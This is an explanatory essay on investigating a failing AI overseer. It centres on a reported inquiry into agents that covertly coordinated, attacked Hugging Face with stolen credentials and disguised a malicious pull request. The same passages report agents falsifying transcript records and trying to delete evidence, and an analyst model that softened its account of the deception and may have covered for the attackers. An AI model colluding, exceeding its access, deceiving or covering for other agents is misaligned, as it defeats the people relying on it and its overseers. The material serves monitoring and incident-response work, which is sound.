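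The company can also measure how much seeing the reviewer's verdicts biases engineers' labels. Two groups of engineers label the same 200 changes, and only one group sees the verdicts. Suppose that group agrees with the reviewer on 95% of the changes and the other group on 85%. The reviewer may have pointed out real problems that the second group missed, so the company needs to test the running product wherever the groups differ. If the tests mostly support the engineers who worked without the verdicts, the other group has adopted some of the reviewer's errors, and its labels don't belong in the anchor.

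## Investigating a suspect overseer: the Hugging Face inquiry

An investigator who arrives after a failure often can't choose good anchors. In August 2026, three researchers had to find out what more than a thousand AI agents had done at OpenAI. The only overseers fast enough to read the evidence were copies of a model that had taken part.

The previous month, OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well an agent can break into software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to reconstruct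 what happened.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) put the total at roughly 10,000 novels' worth of text. The investigators therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol as analysts, spending about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied. These analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest were copies of an unreleased research model.

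### What the analysts got wrong

One analyst missed a large amount of the data while preparing an early chart. Another reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR says errors like these took some time to catch, but doesn't say how these two were caught. A company could catch similar errors sooner by having an ordinary program count the records and compare the total with the number the analyst used.

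A third error was that the analyst didn't make clear that an attacking agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The agent had used stolen credentials to open a draft pull request (a proposed change to the code) in a private Hugging Face repository, and had described the malicious change as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge".

The investigators then had a second analyst, another copy of the same model, review the episode, and it was more lenient than the first. It suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had approval from "the board" and perhaps, as far as it knew, from the repository's owner. The board was the message board where the attackers were planning the attack. The first account was already too mild, but it took people to recognise this, and the second review had only added to the error.

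METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This fits the definition of a manipulated overseer, even though the attackers probably weren't trying to influence any analyst. METR had no evidence that either analyst had understated the deception on purpose. It warned that the same tendency could have distorted its overall picture by making the agents seem less deceptive and their teamwork more impressive.

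The investigators found other errors when they followed up on the analysts' searches. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten hits, of which only three to six were real. An early search for deception missed one important kind entirely. After coming across examples in later work, the investigators ran a new search for that kind specifically, but it still missed several cases that they found in other ways.

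The analysts were about as capable as the attackers, but their reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation". Each analyst could read only a tiny fraction of the evidence, and a message often made sense only to someone who knew what many other agents were doing. An overseer can therefore do well on single transcripts, as the best monitors in Hall and Thompson's pilot did, and still be poor at this kind of work. METR thought that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read so much in six days.

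### How the investigators checked the records

Even an accurate analyst will give a misleading account if the records are incomplete. For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much this selection left out, they took 100 random messages from the board and had an analyst look for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analyst found the agent for only three of them.

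OpenAI searched more carefully and found who had written six, so the analyst had missed half of those that could be found. A larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a wider set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

When the investigators repeated the test on the wider set, an analyst traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact actions that produced them and identified the likely author of six more. METR concluded that the agents in this set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because one untraced message in 100 is also consistent with the set missing about 5% of the activity.

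The wider set of transcripts changed the investigators' understanding of the incident. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, told Patel in an interview that until the third visit they hadn't known whether the agents' talk of holds and vetoes was real coordination or a kind of play-acting. Even better analysts couldn't have settled this without the relevant transcripts.

Tracing messages from the board to the transcripts can't reveal activity that is missing from both. The investigators knew the agents had also communicated elsewhere, for instance by sharing files on an outside service. They thought this was a small part of the agents' communication, but had no complete list to check against.

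The investigators also needed to know the order of events, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. An agent sometimes learned the real time while it worked, for example by checking its computer's clock. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and estimated the times of the actions between them.

To test the method, the investigators hid one known time and predicted it from its neighbours, in about 139,000 cases. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Because this test favoured stretches of transcript with many known times, the investigators also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 tool calls (actions such as running a command). The ten fixed points were accurate to within seconds, and the ten estimates to within a few minutes. However, even if up to a quarter of all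 estimates were badly wrong, a sample of ten could miss them by chance. METR also warned that times near the start or end of a transcript might be off by hours.

### What they couldn't rule out

The investigators didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol telling them any specific lie, but they weren't confident they would have detected one. The model had cooperated with other agents in the attack, and METR thought reading about this might make it more likely to cover for those agents. Cotra didn't believe the model had held back on purpose, but said the method was "completely not robust" to that possibility.

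The investigators also couldn't be sure that the copy of the message board was intact. OpenAI made the copy on July 20, and by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. In the transcripts, the investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, but those transcripts ended on July 13, when agents had less access.

The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. They could not test, for example, what the agents would have done if their tasks had been possible. OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered, agreed its seven questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it.

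### Secure the records, then check the inputs

Suppose the software company's reviewer catches only 80 of its 100 planted bugs one week, which is below the limit on its control chart. Until the company knows why, engineers or an unrelated overseer should review new changes. The company should then proceed in this order:

1. Secure the records.
2. Verify the reviewer's inputs.
3. Rerun cases with an unrelated overseer and with people.
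4. Decide which fault fits.
5. Recheck past verdicts.

The records include the reviewer's instructions, settings, inputs, verdicts and logs, and the exact version of its model. Before anybody starts repairs, the company should copy them to a place where neither the coding agent nor the reviewer can change them. Repairs can destroy evidence, as they did at OpenAI. On July 4, heavy use by agents caused an outage in the system that supplied their software packages, and a security investigation began the next day. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh installation, which erased the messages agents had left on an earlier board. According to Patel, the people responding to the outage seem to have known that agents had found a security flaw, but not that the agents had been using the system to communicate.

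The company should also keep a working copy of the overseer so that it can rerun the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents. A company that rents its reviewer from a vendor should find out how long the vendor keeps old versions available.

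The next step is to check the overseer's inputs, because a sound overseer that rereads a false record will probably repeat the wrong verdict, and the repetition would look like confirmation. In the Hugging Face case, METR estimated that at least 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that agents had falsified as experiments.

The company can use a program to check that every change the reviewer received exactly matches the version in its code store. It is harder to tell whether a log is complete. An engineer could carry out 50 harmless actions, keep a separate list of them, and check that all 50 appear in the log the reviewer reads. If they do, the log is probably losing less than 6% of such actions. But an intruder may have removed only certain kinds of entry, so the 50 should include actions that somebody would want to hide, such as a change to access rights. The company can also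 check the times in the log against the list.

### Rerun the cases and identify the fault

Investigators should rerun the 20 planted bugs that the reviewer missed and a random sample of the real changes it accepted. The unrelated overseer should come from a different developer, have a known hit rate on this kind of work, and not see the reviewer's verdicts. The second analyst in the pull-request episode was a copy of the model it was checking and was commenting on the first analyst's account, so it did not meet the first or last condition.

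People should then judge the cases on which the two overseers differ, plus a random sample of those on which they agree. For the Hugging Face inquiry, Greenblatt and his colleagues checked the most important claims by hand, and tried to get the analysts to present their evidence clearly enough to check. They also read random parts of the transcripts. Such reading is worth doing even when the overseer seems reliable because, as Sloan points out, a person who reads the documents will think of questions beyond those the model was given to answer.

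The reruns help to show which fault the reviewer has, and this determines which of its past verdicts are in doubt.

| Fault | What restores the correct verdict | Past verdicts to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised | Running the approved version on verified inputs | All since the company last confirmed that the approved version and true inputs were in use |
| Manipulated | Removing the misleading feature from the case | All cases with that feature, whatever their date |
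| Degraded | Going back to the older model | All since the last passed test, and earlier ones if the decline began before it |
| Degraded because the work changed | A reviewer suited to the new work | All verdicts on the new kind of work |
| None (the reviewer was always weak on such cases) | Only a better overseer or a person | All cases of that type |

When a reviewer has been manipulated, a paired-presentation test can confirm that the suspected feature was the cause. In the pull-request episode, for example, the investigators could have given an analyst the same facts twice, once with the other agents' approval and once without it.

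If the reviewer picked up bad aims in training, the approved version has them too, and the reruns will make it look merely weak. The investigators faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, because an analyst that wanted to protect the attackers could have written the same mild account as one that had absorbed their viewpoint. One clue is whether the errors favour anybody. A careless analyst should understate and overstate misconduct about equally often, and should make similar errors about agents from other developers. Even a clear bias towards its own developer's agents wouldn't prove intent, but would be a good reason to stop using that model for the job.

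### How far back to recheck

When a control sample fails, US rules require clinical laboratories to evaluate all patient results from the failed run and since the last acceptable one. *Recovering From an Out-of-Control Condition*, by Parvin, Yundt-Pacheco and Williams, explains why some bad results may be older than that. A small fault can go undetected through several control tests, so most of the bad results may come from before the last passed test. A large fault usually makes the next test fail, so nearly all of its bad results come after the last passed test.

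In the six weeks up to the alarm, the software company's reviewer caught 91, 89, 85, 86, 83 and 80 of the 100 bugs planted each week. Only the last result was low enough to raise an alarm, but the vendor had updated the model at the start of the third week. In the four weeks after the update, the reviewer caught 334 of 400 bugs, when a healthy reviewer would have caught about 360. That is more than four standard deviations below the expected figure, so the decline probably began with the update. The company can test this by running the old model on the same planted bugs.

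The company's agent makes about 2,300 changes a week, and the reviewer accepts about 2,170 of them. Engineers have already looked at the flagged changes, so only the accepted ones need rechecking.

| Starting point of the recheck | Accepted changes to recheck | Bugs missed because of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Last passed test (one week) | about 2,170 | 1 or 2 |
| Vendor's update (four weeks) | about 8,700 | about 6 |

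The last column follows from the number of real bugs. The agent produces about 23 serious bugs a week, or 92 in four weeks. With a hit rate of 83.5% instead of 90%, the reviewer missed about six more of them than it should have. If the company went back only to the last passed test, it would leave about three-quarters of these bugs in its product.

At ten minutes each, engineers would need about 1,450 hours to read 8,700 changes. The company could instead run the old model on all of them. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it would flag about 430 acceptable changes, or fewer if the two versions tend to raise the same false alarms. Engineers could read those in about 72 hours. The check would find most of the six bugs, but not the nine or so that the old model would have missed. An unrelated overseer might find some of those nine.

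Without a known date such as the vendor's update, the company has to judge from the size of the decline. If the hit rate falls to 85% just after a weekly test, the tests take about six weeks on average to raise an alarm, so about five-sixths of the extra missed bugs were missed before the last passed test. If it falls to 75%, the alarm nearly always comes in the first week, and only about 6% were missed before the last passed test. Parvin and colleagues add that a small fault produces relatively few bad results. Here that is true of any one week but not of the total, because the fall to 85% lets through about seven extra bugs before the alarm and the fall to 75% lets through fewer than four.

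Parvin and colleagues treat results from before the last passed test as final for practical purposes, because it is usually too late to correct them. But a software company still has last month's code and can usually fix a bug that has reached customers, although it can't undo a leak.

Sometimes the company can narrow the recheck. Westgard QC's *Questions on Patient re-testing after being out-of-control* quotes a laboratory standard that calls for re-examining the "relevant" patient samples, not necessarily all of them. If nearly all the bugs that the reviewer has started to overlook are missing access checks, the company could first recheck changes that affect access. It should still recheck a random sample of the other changes, because the planted bugs may not include every type that the fault affects.

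The company can safely stop its recheck at a passed test only if that test could have detected the fault. If someone edited the reviewer's instructions three months ago to ignore one file, the reviewer may have passed every weekly test since then. The company should then go back to the date of the edit or, if it can't establish that date, to the last time it compared the instructions with the approved version. Making this comparison every week would limit the size of any future recheck.

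The company should also record which verdicts it hasn't rechecked. When OpenAI's investigators received the wider set of transcripts, they redid most of their analysis but didn't have time for all of it. They tried to mark the older results in footnotes so that readers would know which findings were based on less complete records.

The reviewer has to pass another test before it is used again. eCFR's *Analytic Systems* requires a US laboratory that replaces any part that could affect results to rerun its controls before it resumes testing patients' samples. The company should test the reviewer on new planted bugs, not the 20 its engineers have just been studying.
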